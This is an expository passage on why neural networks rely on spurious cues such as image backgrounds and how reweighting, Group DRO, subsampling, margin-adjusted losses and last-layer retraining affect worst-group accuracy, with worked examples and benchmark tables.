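Without group labels, ordinary training fell to 57.5% on CelebA, while margin control reached 70.3–76.7%. Each figure averages only two runs, but all four margin-control losses beat ordinary training on all three datasets in both settings. Changing the learning rate and weight decay (a penalty on large weights) also shifted ordinary training's worst-group accuracy on CelebA by more than 20 points. Puli and colleagues suspect that large values of both help by keeping the margins from growing.

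Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, argue that the max-margin bias can't be the only cause. As the penalty on squared scores becomes very strong, a linear classifier approaches the one that least squares would give, which fits the scores as closely as possible to $+1$ and $-1$. That classifier can also be dominated by the cue. In their model, the data form clusters whose centres lie in perpendicular directions. Cluster $k$ holds a share $\pi_k$ of the data, its centre is at distance $r_k$ from the origin, and the average variance within clusters is $\sigma^2$ in every direction. The weight along the direction of cluster $k$ then has size

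$$|w_k| = \frac{\pi_k r_k}{\sigma^2 + \pi_k r_k^2}.$$

If the clusters have no spread, $\pi_k$ cancels, so cluster sizes don't affect the weights. But when $r_k = 1$ and $\sigma^2 = 1$, a cluster with 47.5% of the data gets a weight of 0.32, while one with 2.5% gets 0.024. Directions shared by the majority examples therefore dominate, even though the calculation doesn't maximise a margin.

The two results are compatible because they assume different data. Puli and colleagues' guarantee requires a core feature that is identical for all examples of a class, while Lim and colleagues allow examples to vary within a cluster, so there may be no direction that gives them all the same margin. Real birds vary, so the second assumption is closer to practice. Margin control reached about 80% on Waterbirds, well below the 95.5% that Kirichenko and colleagues reached on plain grey backgrounds. The training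 set-ups differed, but the gap suggests that shortcut reliance has other causes too.

### What the network learns first

The max-margin argument concerns where training ends up, while other explanations concern the order in which a network learns features. Simplicity bias is the tendency to learn simple features in preference to complex ones. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) built datasets in which several features each predicted the label perfectly, but the simplest took fewer linear pieces to read than the others. They trained fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks and scrambled one kind of feature at a time. Scrambling the simplest feature reduced the AUC to 0.5, no better than guessing. Scrambling all the complex ones left it at 1.0, so the networks' answers had not depended on them. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden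 Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) later defined the bias rigorously for networks with one hidden layer and established that it occurs in them.

Simplicity in this sense could explain why a network learns a forest background before the shape of a bird. It can't explain the 300-number task, where the cue and the core feature are single numbers and equally simple. Puli and colleagues also object that simplicity bias describes early training and doesn't explain why the network fails to learn the better feature later. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) reports that the bias also does harm when the data are balanced and there is no obvious shortcut. This happens because some groups are more complex for the model than others, and balancing the groups doesn't remove that difference.

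An early lead can also last a long time. Nagarajan and colleagues call one cause of this statistical skew, and the dataset with one point per group is enough to show it. Let $c$ be the weight on the core feature and $s$ the weight on an equally large cue that matches the label 95% of the time. With the exponential loss, training minimises

$$0.95\, e^{-(c+s)} + 0.05\, e^{-(c-s)}.$$

Starting from zero, $s$ at first grows 0.9 times as fast as $c$. It levels off at $\tfrac12 \ln 19 \approx 1.47$, where the majority and minority contributions to its gradient cancel, while $c$ keeps growing logarithmically with training time. At time 1,000 (the number of steps multiplied by a small step size), $c$ is about 6.1, so the cue has roughly a quarter of the core feature's weight. After a thousand times more training, it still has about a ninth. The max-margin classifier gives the cue no weight, but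 no practical training run would get very close to this. If both values of the cue were equally common within each class, $s$ would stay at zero.

In a nonlinear network, the cue can also slow the learning of the core feature. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, analysed inputs of $d$ numbers, each $+1$ or $-1$. The label depends on whether the first two numbers differ, a rule known as XOR that no linear classifier can compute. The third number is the cue and agrees with the label except in a fraction $\lambda$ of examples. They trained a network with one hidden layer by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), using fresh examples at every step so that it could not rely on memorisation.

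Training had two main phases. In the first, the weights on the cue grew exponentially, and soon the network's answers depended on the cue alone. The weights on the XOR feature grew at a similar rate but started much smaller. In the second phase, the majority examples had large margins and contributed little to the gradient, so there was almost no gradient left to increase the XOR weights. The proof shows that accuracy approaches 100% on majority examples and 0% on minority examples, even though the same amount of training would have been enough to learn XOR if the cue were absent.

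The full proof requires the minority share to shrink towards zero as $d$ grows, which is an extreme correlation. Simulations with a fixed share gave a milder result, in which the weights on the cue grew and then shrank, and some neurons learned XOR later in training. In a simplified single-neuron model, LaBonte and Muthukumar derived the rate at which the XOR feature then grows as $2\lambda(1-\lambda)\ln\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda}$. The rate is about 0.28 when minority examples make up 5% of the data and 0.014 when they make up 0.1%, so the core feature can take about twenty times as long to develop when exceptions are rarer.

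Lim and colleagues looked for a similar ordering in a pretrained ResNet-18. They used the neural tangent kernel, which describes how a training step on one example changes the network's output on another. On Waterbirds and CelebA, the labelling that the network tended to learn matched the kernel's fastest-learned directions better than the true labels did. But they had identified that labelling from the network's predictions, so some of the match resulted from their method.

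### Using a feature and encoding it

A network encodes a feature if a probe can recover it from the representation, and uses the feature if changing it in the input changes the output. Shah and colleagues' scrambling test measures only use, because a feature can be present in earlier layers without affecting the output. Kirichenko and colleagues used probes to recover core features from networks whose own answers relied heavily on the cue.

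The max-margin argument can explain why a classifier underuses a core feature even when that feature is fully encoded. In the 300-number task, the core feature is one of the inputs, so the classifier had perfect access to it but gave it too little weight. The whitening result shows the same problem in a real network. Both Waterbirds probes received the same frozen representation, so the 13.5-point difference came entirely from how the last layer weighted it. The encoder had kept information about the birds that the plain probe failed to use.

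The order of learning can also affect what the network encodes. In LaBonte and Muthukumar's simulations with a fixed minority share, some neurons came to respond to XOR and others to the cue, and the network never fully forgot the cue. A new last layer could give more weight to the XOR neurons and less to the cue neurons. Under the extreme correlation in their proof, however, the weights on the XOR feature stay close to their random starting values, so a new last layer would have little XOR signal to use.

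## What reweighting does when the whole network is trained

If a network relies on the background because the background predicts the label in most training images, one remedy is to train the whole network with weights that make the groups count equally. But these weights gradually lose their effect once the network fits every training example, which many networks can do.

### A worked example

The example simplifies a model that Sagawa and colleagues analysed in their 2020 paper. There are 990 majority examples and 10 minority examples. To keep the signs simple, multiply every input by its label, so that a positive score is always correct. Each example then has

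- a core coordinate of 1,
- a cue coordinate of $+5$ in the majority and $-5$ in the minority,
- a private coordinate of 10, which is zero in every other example.

The private coordinate stands for the accidental details that let a network memorise a single image.

Let $c$ be the weight on the core coordinate and $u$ the cue's contribution to a majority score, so that the weight on the cue is $u/5$. The core and the cue together give a majority example a score of $c+u$ and a minority example $c-u$. The private coordinates must supply whatever is missing from a margin of 1. The squared norm of the classifier is therefore

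$$c^2 + \frac{u^2}{25} + 990\left(\frac{1-c-u}{10}\right)^2 + 10\left(\frac{1-c+u}{10}\right)^2 .$$

Training on separable data tends towards the max-margin classifier, which makes this norm as small as possible. Setting the two derivatives to zero gives

$$22c + 19.6u = 20, \qquad 19.6c + 20.08u = 19.6,$$

and so $c \approx 0.303$ and $u \approx 0.681$. A majority example gets 0.98 of its margin from the core and the cue and almost nothing from its private coordinate. A minority example gets $0.303 - 0.681 = -0.378$ from them, and its private coordinate makes up the other 1.378. The classifier has memorised it. A new minority example has a private coordinate that the classifier gives no weight, so it scores $-0.378$ and comes out wrong. Without the cue, the smallest possible squared norm would be 0.91 instead of 0.30.

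Now make each minority example count 99 times as much, which balances the groups. The max-margin problem requires every margin to be at least 1, and the weights appear nowhere in that requirement. Its solution is the same for any positive weights. In terms of the loss $e^{-m}$, where $m$ is the margin, a weight of 99 has the effect of a fixed shift:

$$99\,e^{-m} = e^{-(m - \ln 99)} \approx e^{-(m-4.6)} .$$

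A shift of 4.6 is large when the margins are near zero, but training on separable data increases the margins without limit, so the shift becomes negligible. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (2021) notes that earlier work had shown that the effect of the weights vanishes only in the case of losses with exponential tails, like this one. If the loss fell like $1/m$ instead, a weight of 99 would divide the margin by 99 rather than shift it, and the weights would still have an effect however large the margins became.

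Reweighting does help at the start. From a classifier of all zeros, the first step of gradient descent moves the cue's weight by an amount proportional to $990 \times 5 - 10 \times 99 \times 5 = 0$, while the core's weight rises. But the same step also raises the private weights, 99 times as much for a minority example as for a majority one. The minority margins grow almost six times as fast, so the minority losses shrink sooner and no longer offset the majority's effect on the cue's weight. With small steps, the cue overtakes the core long before any margin reaches 1. The private coordinates in this example are very large, which makes memorising unusually easy. Real networks take longer to memorise an image, so reweighting can help for longer.

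### Experiments with extreme weights

Byrd and Lipton (2019), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, tested whether the same thing happens in deep networks. They trained a convolutional network to tell cats from dogs, using 5,000 small photographs of each, for 1,000 passes through the data. They weighted the two classes at 17 different ratios, from 256:1 to 1:256, and repeated every run from nine random starting points. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the network labelled as dogs, but by the end there was no clear relation between the weights and that number.

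The networks also tended to agree on individual images. Byrd and Lipton took a majority vote of the nine runs at each weight ratio, and on average 82% of the 17 votes agreed on a test image's label. Runs with the same weights but different starting points agreed 78% of the time. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because voting smooths out some of the random variation, but even extreme weights seem to have had little effect by then.

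The weights still had little effect when Byrd and Lipton flipped 5% of the training labels in each class, as long as the network could fit all the training labels, including the wrong ones. They flipped labels so that no rule could be right about every example. With correct labels, a perfect classifier gets every cat and dog right whatever the weights, which could have explained why the weights changed so little.

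The effect of the weights took a long time to fade. In another experiment, they fine-tuned BERT to judge whether two sentences have the same meaning. People usually fine-tune BERT for three or four passes through the data, but with the more extreme weights, the share of pairs it classified as paraphrases took over 100 passes to settle. Many practical training runs presumably end while the weights still have some influence, which may be why reweighting so often appears to work.

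An L2 penalty, which adds a multiple of the squared norm of the parameters to the loss, restored part of the weights' effect, but dropout, which switches off random units during training, did not. The theory predicts this difference because only the penalty stops the norm from growing. A residual network still responded to the weights after 1,000 passes with batch normalisation, which rescales the signals between layers, but not without it. Byrd and Lipton could not identify the mechanism. They were also uneasy about using the penalty as a remedy, because the effect of the weights then depends on the size of the penalty, and the weighting problem provides no basis for choosing that size.

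### What the weights can still change

Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, supplied the theory. For a linear classifier on separable data, they proved that the distance between its direction after $t$ steps and the max-margin direction is at most a constant multiple of

$$\frac{\log n + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p^* \,\|\, \omega) + M}{\gamma^* \log t} .$$

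Here $n$ is the number of examples, $\gamma^*$ is the largest possible margin, $\omega$ is the list of loss weights scaled to sum to 1, and $M$ limits how extreme they are. The max-margin classifier is a combination of the examples, $p^*$ lists each example's share in it, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the weights are from those shares. The weights affect only the numerator, so they can change how fast the bound shrinks but not the classifier that training approaches.

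In the worked example, the ten minority examples have about 45% of the total share because they are the hard ones. Weights that give the minority half the total are close to that, while the default weights give it only 1%. Going by that term of the bound, balancing the groups would speed up the approach to a classifier that relies on the cue. But this is only an upper bound, and the term $M$ grows with more extreme weights, so balancing may not have this effect.

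Xu and colleagues proved a weaker result for nonlinear networks. If the network can separate the data and the penalty on its parameters shrinks to zero, the smallest margin, scaled by the size of the parameters, reaches the same maximum for any bounded weights on the examples. The proof covers networks without bias terms. It also concerns only the size of the margin, and two nonlinear networks with equal margins could still classify new examples differently.

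When the data are not separable, the weights have a permanent effect, because the classifier must get some examples wrong and the weights help determine which. *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) studies the choice of weights in a similar case, a last layer with too few parameters to fit all its data.

### Larger networks

Reweighting should work less well for larger networks because they can memorise more easily. Sagawa and colleagues tested this in 2020 by training networks of different widths on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs in which gender is the cue for blond hair, with every group given equal weight. The narrowest network had a worst-group error of 12.4% on the training data and 25.6% on the test data. As width increased, training error fell to zero and average test error also fell, but worst-group test error rose above 60%.

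In one experiment on Waterbirds, researchers kept a pretrained encoder frozen and fitted classifiers on random combinations of its outputs. Worst-group test error was 26.6% with 90 combinations, but the lowest it reached was 42.4% once there were enough combinations to fit every training image.

They used synthetic data to check that the cue was responsible. Larger models no longer did worse on the worst group when the cue was replaced with noise that carried no information about the label, or when the groups were equal in size. Their explanation is that a classifier that relies on the cue has to memorise only the minority, as in the worked example, while one that relies on a noisier core feature has to memorise every example in which the noise hides that feature, whatever its group.

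They proved this for a linear model with many noise coordinates, where majority examples make up at least 2,000 of every 2,001. In that setting, the max-margin classifier misclassifies at least two thirds of the worst group. Without the noise coordinates, the reweighted classifier's error on that group is below one quarter in the limit of infinite data. The theorem's majority share is far more extreme than in Waterbirds or CelebA, so the theorem shows that the mechanism exists but not how strong it is in those datasets.

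However, in *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024) found that when they fine-tuned pretrained networks and balanced the classes in a way that suited the dataset, larger networks generally had better worst-group accuracy.

### Why weights help early in training

If the weights affect the network only early in training, one can stop training while they still have an effect. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, examined that early period using four classes of handwritten digits, two with 100 training images each and two with 10. A network trained with the ordinary loss separated the two common digits from each other by step 40, the common digits from the rare ones by step 150, and the two rare digits from each other by step 183. A network trained with weights inversely proportional to class size had improved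 evenly on all four by step 70.

They explain the order with a simplified model that has no encoder, so training adjusts the last layer and each example's representation directly. The time to learn a distinction is inversely proportional to how strongly it appears in the table of training labels. If the common classes have $R$ times as many examples as the rare ones, the distinction between two common classes is $\sqrt{R}$ times as strong as that between two rare ones. For $R = 10$, the distinction between rare classes takes about 3.2 times as long to learn. Weights proportional to one over the square root of class size cancel this factor exactly. The final state is the same with or without the weights, because the model can fit all the labels.

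This model has no input images, so it can't contain a cue that many examples share. It explains why a reweighted network learns about rare classes sooner, but it doesn't show whether the network also learns core features sooner.

### Strong regularisation and Group DRO

In the paper that introduced Waterbirds, Sagawa and colleagues went beyond fixed weights. Their method, group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO), minimises the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

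$$\min_\theta \max_g L_g(\theta).$$

The algorithm keeps a weight $q_g$ for each group, with all the weights adding up to 1. At each step, it draws a group $g$ and an example from it, computes the loss $\ell$, and makes three updates:

$$q_g \leftarrow q_g\, e^{\eta_q \ell}, \qquad q \leftarrow \frac{q}{\sum_{g'} q_{g'}}, \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta_\theta\, q_g \nabla_\theta \ell .$$

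The step sizes $\eta_q$ and $\eta_\theta$ control how fast the group weights and the network change. If $\eta_q$ is 0.1, a loss of 2 multiplies a group's weight by 1.22, but a loss of 0.1 multiplies it by only 1.01. Groups with high losses therefore gain weight until the network improves on them.

Group DRO also fails when the network fits every training example. The worst group's training loss is then close to zero, so an ordinarily trained network is already nearly optimal under the Group DRO objective. Sagawa and colleagues therefore tried a much stronger L2 penalty than usual and, separately, stopping training after a few passes through the data. The table gives worst-group test accuracy.

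| Dataset | Method | Usual settings | Strong L2 penalty | Early stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Ordinary training | 60.0% | 21.3% | 6.7% |
| Waterbirds | Group DRO | 76.9% | 84.6% | 86.0% |
| CelebA | Ordinary training | 41.1% | 37.8% | 25.0% |
| CelebA | Group DRO | 41.1% | 86.7% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI | Ordinary training | 65.7% | – | 66.0% |
| MultiNLI | Group DRO | 66.4% | – | 77.7% |

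Regularisation without any weighting made ordinary training worse on both image datasets. When a network can't fit every example, minimising the average loss tends to leave the rare ones poorly fitted. Group DRO alone had no effect on CelebA and almost none on MultiNLI. Combining it with regularisation raised worst-group accuracy by 12 to 47 points over ordinary training with the usual settings. Waterbirds is a partial exception, since Group DRO gained 17 points there even though the networks trained with and without it both classified every training image correctly. The theory describes the eventual result of training, and a run of ordinary length can stop well short of that.

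Even with a strong penalty, small groups have a larger gap between training and test accuracy than large ones. Sagawa and colleagues compensated by adding $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss before selecting the group with the highest loss, where $n_g$ is the group's size and $C$ is a tunable constant. This raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5%.

They also compared Group DRO with upsampling the smaller groups. After tuning both, upsampling reached 88.0% on Waterbirds and 83.3% on CelebA, against 91.4% and 88.9% for Group DRO. So most of the gain on the image datasets came from equal weights and regularisation, without adaptive weighting. But on MultiNLI, upsampling reached only 64.8%, below ordinary training at 66.4%, while Group DRO reached 77.7%. Equal weights don't guarantee equal losses, because some groups are harder to fit.

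### Subsampling

Discarding majority examples changes the max-margin classifier itself, because each example that goes takes its constraint with it. Suppose we keep only 10 of the 990 majority examples in the worked example. The two groups are now mirror images in the cue, so the smallest-norm solution has $u = 0$. The squared norm becomes

$$c^2 + 20\left(\frac{1-c}{10}\right)^2,$$

which is smallest at $c = 1/6 \approx 0.17$. New examples from both groups score 0.17 and come out right. The classifier still memorises, and gets five sixths of every training margin that way, but it no longer has a majority for whom the cue saves effort.

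*Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) proves that, for max-margin classifiers, subsampling all groups to the same size lowers worst-group error if the data are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are fairly common. Sagawa and colleagues found that subsampling reversed the effect of network size. On CelebA, a large network trained on a balanced 3.4% of the data had a worst-group error of 15.1%, compared with 25.6% for the best reweighted network, a small one trained on all the data. The two networks had about the same average error.

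Youbi Idrissi and colleagues then compared the methods on four datasets, trying 50 random combinations of settings for each method on each dataset. They used group labels on validation data to choose the settings and the stopping point. The last column shows how far average worst-group accuracy fell when they considered only runs with no early stopping and a weak penalty.

| Method | CelebA | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Average | Loss with weak regularisation |
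|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 79.7% | 85.5% | 67.6% | 61.3% | 73.5% | 9.4 points |
| Upsampling groups | 84.3% | 87.6% | 69.6% | 72.0% | 78.4% | 12.0 points |
| Subsampling groups | 85.6% | 89.1% | 68.9% | 71.8% | 78.8% | 1.5 points |
| Group DRO | 86.9% | 87.1% | 78.0% | 69.9% | 80.5% | 10.3 points |

With careful tuning, upsampling and subsampling are about equally good. Without regularisation, upsampling loses its advantage while subsampling keeps nearly all of its own, as the max-margin argument predicts. Subsampling was also much faster, at 5 minutes per pass against 33. Tuning matters even for ordinary training, which reached 85.5% on Waterbirds in this experiment but 60.0% in the earlier one by Sagawa and colleagues. A method's gain over ordinary training depends heavily on how well the researchers tuned that baseline.

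On Waterbirds, the best upsampling runs used the strongest penalty tested and stopped after 3 of a possible 360 passes, while the best subsampling runs continued for about 175. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues point out that stopping this early makes upsampling resemble subsampling. If each pass draws as many images as the training set contains, three passes include each waterbird on land about 64 times but only about 64% of the landbirds on land at all.

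MultiNLI was again the exception, with Group DRO more than 8 points ahead. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues conjecture that negation words are too rare in MultiNLI to dominate training, so removing the correlation helps little and discards a lot of data. Subsampling leaves 1,521 examples in each of the six groups, or about 4% of the training set in total.

### Losses that change the margins

It is also possible to keep all the data and change what the loss demands of each group. Kini, Oymak and colleagues (2021), in *Label-Imbalanced and Group-Sensitive Classification under Overparameterization*, combined three kinds of adjustment in what they call the vector-scaling loss. For an example in group $g$ with margin $m$, it is

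$$\omega_g \log\left(1 + e^{\iota_g}\, e^{-\Delta_g m}\right).$$

The factor $\omega_g$ is an ordinary weight, $\iota_g$ shifts the margin, and $\Delta_g$ multiplies it. For linear classifiers on separable data, $\omega_g$ and $\iota_g$ provably have no effect in the limit. $\Delta_g$ does have an effect, because a group with $\Delta_g = 1/3$ needs a margin three times as large as a group with $\Delta_g = 1$ to reach the same loss. If the minority has $\Delta_g = 1/3$ and the majority has $\Delta_g = 1$, training approaches a classifier with a margin of at least 3 for the minority and at least 1 for the majority.

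In the worked example, those constraints give $c \approx 0.578$ and $u \approx 0.392$. A new minority example scores $+0.19$ and a new majority example $+0.97$, so both are classified correctly. Memorising a minority example now requires larger weights, so the model relies more on the core feature and less on the cue. The minority's margin must be at least about 2.34 times the majority's for this to work. The right ratio depends on the data, so in practice one would have to tune it.

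The multiplier does harm early in training. When the network's outputs are all zero, the loss has the same gradient as if $\Delta_g$ were an ordinary weight, so a multiplier of 1/3 makes the minority count a third as much. Kini and colleagues therefore combine the multiplier with the additive shift, which counteracts this initial harm and speeds up convergence.

### Class balancing that fails over time

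Unlike all these methods, which need a group label for every training example, class balancing needs only class labels, and it sometimes helps the worst group too. LaBonte and colleagues tested whether this benefit lasts when training continues until the loss is almost zero. On CelebA and CivilComments, where one class is about six and eight times as large as the other, respectively, worst-group accuracy collapsed as training went on, whether they upsampled or upweighted the smaller class, and ended no higher than it did without balancing.

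LaBonte and colleagues believe that the networks overfit to the minority group within the smaller class. On CelebA, this group is blond men, and class balancing either samples them several times as often or gives them several times as much weight. The researchers did not test this explanation separately, but it fits the worked example, in which a larger weight makes an example's private coordinate grow faster.

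Cutting the larger class down to the size of the smaller one worked better on CelebA, because it keeps every blond man. It lowered worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, where the larger class is landbirds and cutting it by a factor of 3.31 also reduces the landbirds on water from 184 to about 56. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues had advised against this kind of subsampling altogether, after it scored 10 points below ordinary training on CivilComments. The results of LaBonte and colleagues suggest avoiding it only when the larger class contains a small minority group.

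They also propose a compromise that discards part of the larger class and then upsamples the smaller one to match. The network trains on more varied majority-class data than with subsampling alone, and repeats the rare examples less often than with upsampling alone. This gave the best worst-group accuracy of the class-balancing methods on Waterbirds and CivilComments. On CelebA, it greatly reduced the collapse but did not beat plain subsampling. Well-tuned early stopping also seems to prevent the collapse, but choosing when to stop generally requires validation data with group labels, which class balancing was supposed to make unnecessary.

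## Refitting only the last layer on balanced data

Most methods that retrain the whole network use validation data with group labels, at least to choose settings and decide when to stop training. Kirichenko and colleagues argued in 2022 that anyone who has such data should fit part of the model on it, and their method, DFR, fits the last layer.

### The procedure

1. Train the whole network on the biased training set, without weights or group labels.
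2. Discard the last layer, freeze the encoder, and compute the representation $z$ of each validation example once.
3. Draw a balanced subset of the validation set by keeping all of the smallest group and an equal number of random examples from every other group.
4. Rescale each entry of $z$ to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and fit a logistic regression on the subset $B$ by solving

$$\min_{w,\,b}\; \|w\|_1 + C \sum_{i \in B} \log\left(1 + e^{-y_i (w^\top z_i + b)}\right),$$

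where $y_i$ is $+1$ or $-1$ and $\|w\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights.

5. Repeat the draw and the fit ten times, and average the ten sets of weights.

The only setting to tune is $C$, which sets the weight of the fit to the data relative to the penalty. Kirichenko and colleagues tried seven values between 0.01 and 1, fitting on half of the validation set and checking worst-group accuracy on the other half. They then refitted on the whole validation set with the best value.

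On Waterbirds, each balanced subset has 133 images per group, or 532 in total, while a ResNet-50 representation has 2,048 entries. With so many more weights than images, a linear classifier can fit the subset in many ways, most of which use entries unrelated to birds. The L1 penalty, $\|w\|_1$, removes most of these entries. It grows at the same rate however small a weight is, so a weight stays at exactly zero unless its entry reduces the loss faster than the penalty grows. A squared penalty barely grows near zero, so it leaves small weights on nearly every entry. Without the L1 penalty, worst-group accuracy fell from 92.9% to 87.7% on Waterbirds and from 88.3% to 86.0% on CelebA.

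DFR uses more of the data by averaging the weights from fits on different balanced subsets. CelebA's validation set has nearly 20,000 images but only 182 blond men, so a balanced subset holds 728 images. A single fit reached about 85% worst-group accuracy, and the average of three reached 88.6%. Because the score is linear in the weights, averaging the weights is the same as averaging the classifiers' scores.

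Refitting more of the network on the same small sets didn't help. Retraining the last two layers gave 93.1% on Waterbirds, the same as retraining the last layer alone in that comparison, and 87.2% on CelebA, about a point lower. Retraining the last block of layers gave 90.7% and 83.0%, and retraining everything from scratch gave 35.6% and 77.8%. DFR also takes little compute, because the encoder processes each image only once. Once the representations were stored, fitting a last layer on 1.2 million images took minutes on a single graphics processor.

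### Evidence that the encoder has learned the core feature

DFR can work only if the representation encodes the core feature. Kirichenko and colleagues checked this on Waterbirds by training networks on several versions of the data. They tested each network on the usual images and on the same birds against a plain grey background. The table shows worst-group accuracy.

| Training images | Usual test images | Birds on grey |
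|---|---|---|
| Background matches the bird 50% of the time | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Background matches 95% of the time | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background always matches | 38.4% | 94% |
| Birds on grey only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

The network trained without any minority examples did worse than guessing on the usual images because the background misled it. When the background was removed, it recognised birds nearly as well as a network trained on images without backgrounds. The result was similar when the task was reversed, so that the network had to name the background and the bird was the cue. Accuracy was then 36.1% on the usual images and 92.7% with the birds removed.

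The network in the last row was trained only on grey backgrounds, so it can't have learned that water goes with waterbirds. Yet on the usual images it did hardly better than the network trained with the 95% correlation, presumably because the unfamiliar backgrounds caused errors. Low worst-group accuracy alone therefore doesn't prove that a network relies on a shortcut.

All these networks started from weights trained on ImageNet, which contains many birds, so they may have been able to tell birds apart before they saw Waterbirds. A second experiment avoids this problem by starting from random weights. Kirichenko and colleagues built "Dominoes" images, with a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half as the cue and a harder picture in the bottom half as the core feature. They varied how often the halves matched in training and then fitted a linear probe on balanced data. Each cell below gives the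 network's own worst-group accuracy, then the probe's, as reported in the first version of their paper.

| Bottom half | Halves always match | 99% match | 95% match | Network trained without the cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten 7 or 9 | 0% / 99% | 99% / 99% | 99% / 99% | 100% |
| Coat or dress | 0% / 90% | 72% / 94% | 83% / 95% | 97% |
| Car or truck | 0% / 62% | 0% / 81% | 82% / 90% | 90% |

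The most striking result is for cars and trucks at 99% correlation. The network got every image in its worst group wrong, but a new last layer on the same encoder got 81% right. When the correlation was perfect, the new layer's accuracy fell to 62%, not far above guessing.

The other results for a perfect correlation look better than they are. As a control, Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network on the 0s and 1s alone, without the bottom half of the images, and fitted the same kind of probe on its representation of the full images. The probe reached 92.5% on the 7s and 9s, 92.1% on the clothes and 61.4% on the vehicles. An encoder trained to read digits evidently retains a good deal of information about any simple shape. With a perfect correlation, the network trained on full images did better than this control only on the 7s and 9s, so its 90% on clothes is no evidence that this training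 taught it anything about clothes. With correlations of 99% and 95%, it did better than the control in all three cases, though by only 2 or 3 points on clothes.

They found a similar pattern for handwritten digits in five classes, with colour as the cue. A small network trained without the correlation had a worst-group accuracy of 94.5%. When colour matched the class 95% of the time, this accuracy fell to 40.8%, but DFR raised it to 91.6%. When colour matched 99.5% or 100% of the time, it fell to zero, and DFR raised it to 80.4% and 77.3% respectively, still 14 to 17 points below the network trained without the correlation.

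### Results on the four benchmarks

The table compares DFR with ordinary training and with Group DRO. Each cell gives worst-group accuracy and then mean accuracy.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Group DRO | DFR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% / 98.1% | 91.4% / 93.5% | 92.9% / 94.2% |
| CelebA | 46.9% / 95.3% | 88.9% / 92.9% | 88.3% / 91.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% / 82.8% | 77.7% / 81.4% | 74.7% / 82.1% |
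| CivilComments | 55.6% / 92.1% | 69.9% / 88.9% | 70.1% / 87.2% |

DFR matched or slightly beat Group DRO on three datasets and was 3 points behind on MultiNLI, the language inference task. It lowered mean accuracy by about 4 points on Waterbirds and CelebA, 5 on CivilComments, and less than 1 on MultiNLI. Some loss is unavoidable if the method works, because the cue helps on the majority groups, which dominate the mean.

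Group DRO and DFR had different information. Group DRO needs a group label for every training example, while DFR needs group labels only for the validation set. But DFR fits weights on the validation data, which Group DRO uses only for tuning. This is a real advantage on Waterbirds, where the validation set has 133 waterbirds on land and the training set has only 56. The advantage is much smaller on CelebA, which has 182 blond men in the validation set and 1,387 in the training set.

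Spread Spurious Attribute is a fairer comparison because it uses exactly the same information as DFR. It infers the groups of the training examples from the validation labels, then trains on those groups. It did better than DFR on CelebA (89.8%) and MultiNLI (76.6%), worse on Waterbirds (89.0%), and tied on CivilComments. Overall, refitting the last layer did about as well as this more elaborate procedure.

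Kirichenko and colleagues fine-tuned an entire ImageNet-pretrained network on only the balanced validation images, without the biased training set. It reached 89.3% on Waterbirds and 84.4% on CelebA. DFR was about 4 points better on each, so the encoder gained something useful from the biased data, but a few hundred balanced images and a pretrained network account for most of the improvement over ordinary training.

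DFR's results also depended little on how well the original network performed. A network trained on Waterbirds with a stronger penalty on large weights had a worst-group accuracy of 24.1% before DFR and 88.0% after.

### Why new data works better than reused training data

Collecting a separate balanced set is inconvenient when the training set already contains minority examples, so Kirichenko and colleagues tried drawing the balanced subset from the training data. They also trained a variant of the encoder without the minority groups, so that the refit used minority examples the encoder had never seen. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

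| Data for the last layer | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out validation data | 92.9% | 88.3% | 74.7% | 70.1% |
| Reused training data | 90.2% | 80.7% | 71.5% | 58.0% |
| Training data, minority groups hidden from the encoder | 89.9% | 89.0% | 73.0% | 66.5% |

Their explanation is a mismatch between the representations of old and new examples:

1. Ordinary training continues until the network fits nearly all its training examples, including the few that break the correlation.
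2. To fit those, the encoder learns accidental details of each one, which move its representation towards the rest of its class.
3. A last layer refitted on the same examples finds them already in the right place and can rely on those details.
4. A new minority example lacks the details. Its representation lands somewhere else, and the last layer has not learned what to do with it.

In a two-dimensional plot of the representations of Waterbirds images, the minority groups in the reused training data lay in a different place from the same groups in the test data. The two coincided when the encoder had not been trained on the minority images.

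CelebA gives the best evidence that refitting works better on data the encoder wasn't trained on. The reused training data has more than seven times as many blond men as the validation set, yet refitting on it gave a much worse classifier, so a shortage of examples can't be the reason. Training the encoder without those men but still using them for the refit raised worst-group accuracy by 8 points. The Waterbirds result is less clear. The reused subset had only 56 images per group, compared with 133 in the validation set, which could explain a difference of under 3 points, and training the encoder without the minority groups didn't help. Later papers have proposed further explanations for the gain from held-out data.

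The bottom row is also some of the strongest evidence for the claim. Ordinary training on CivilComments without minority examples produced a network with 8.4% worst-group accuracy, because every toxic comment in the training data mentioned a demographic group and no harmless one did. Refitting the last layer raised this to 66.5%. On CelebA, it raised worst-group accuracy from 21.7% to 89.0%.

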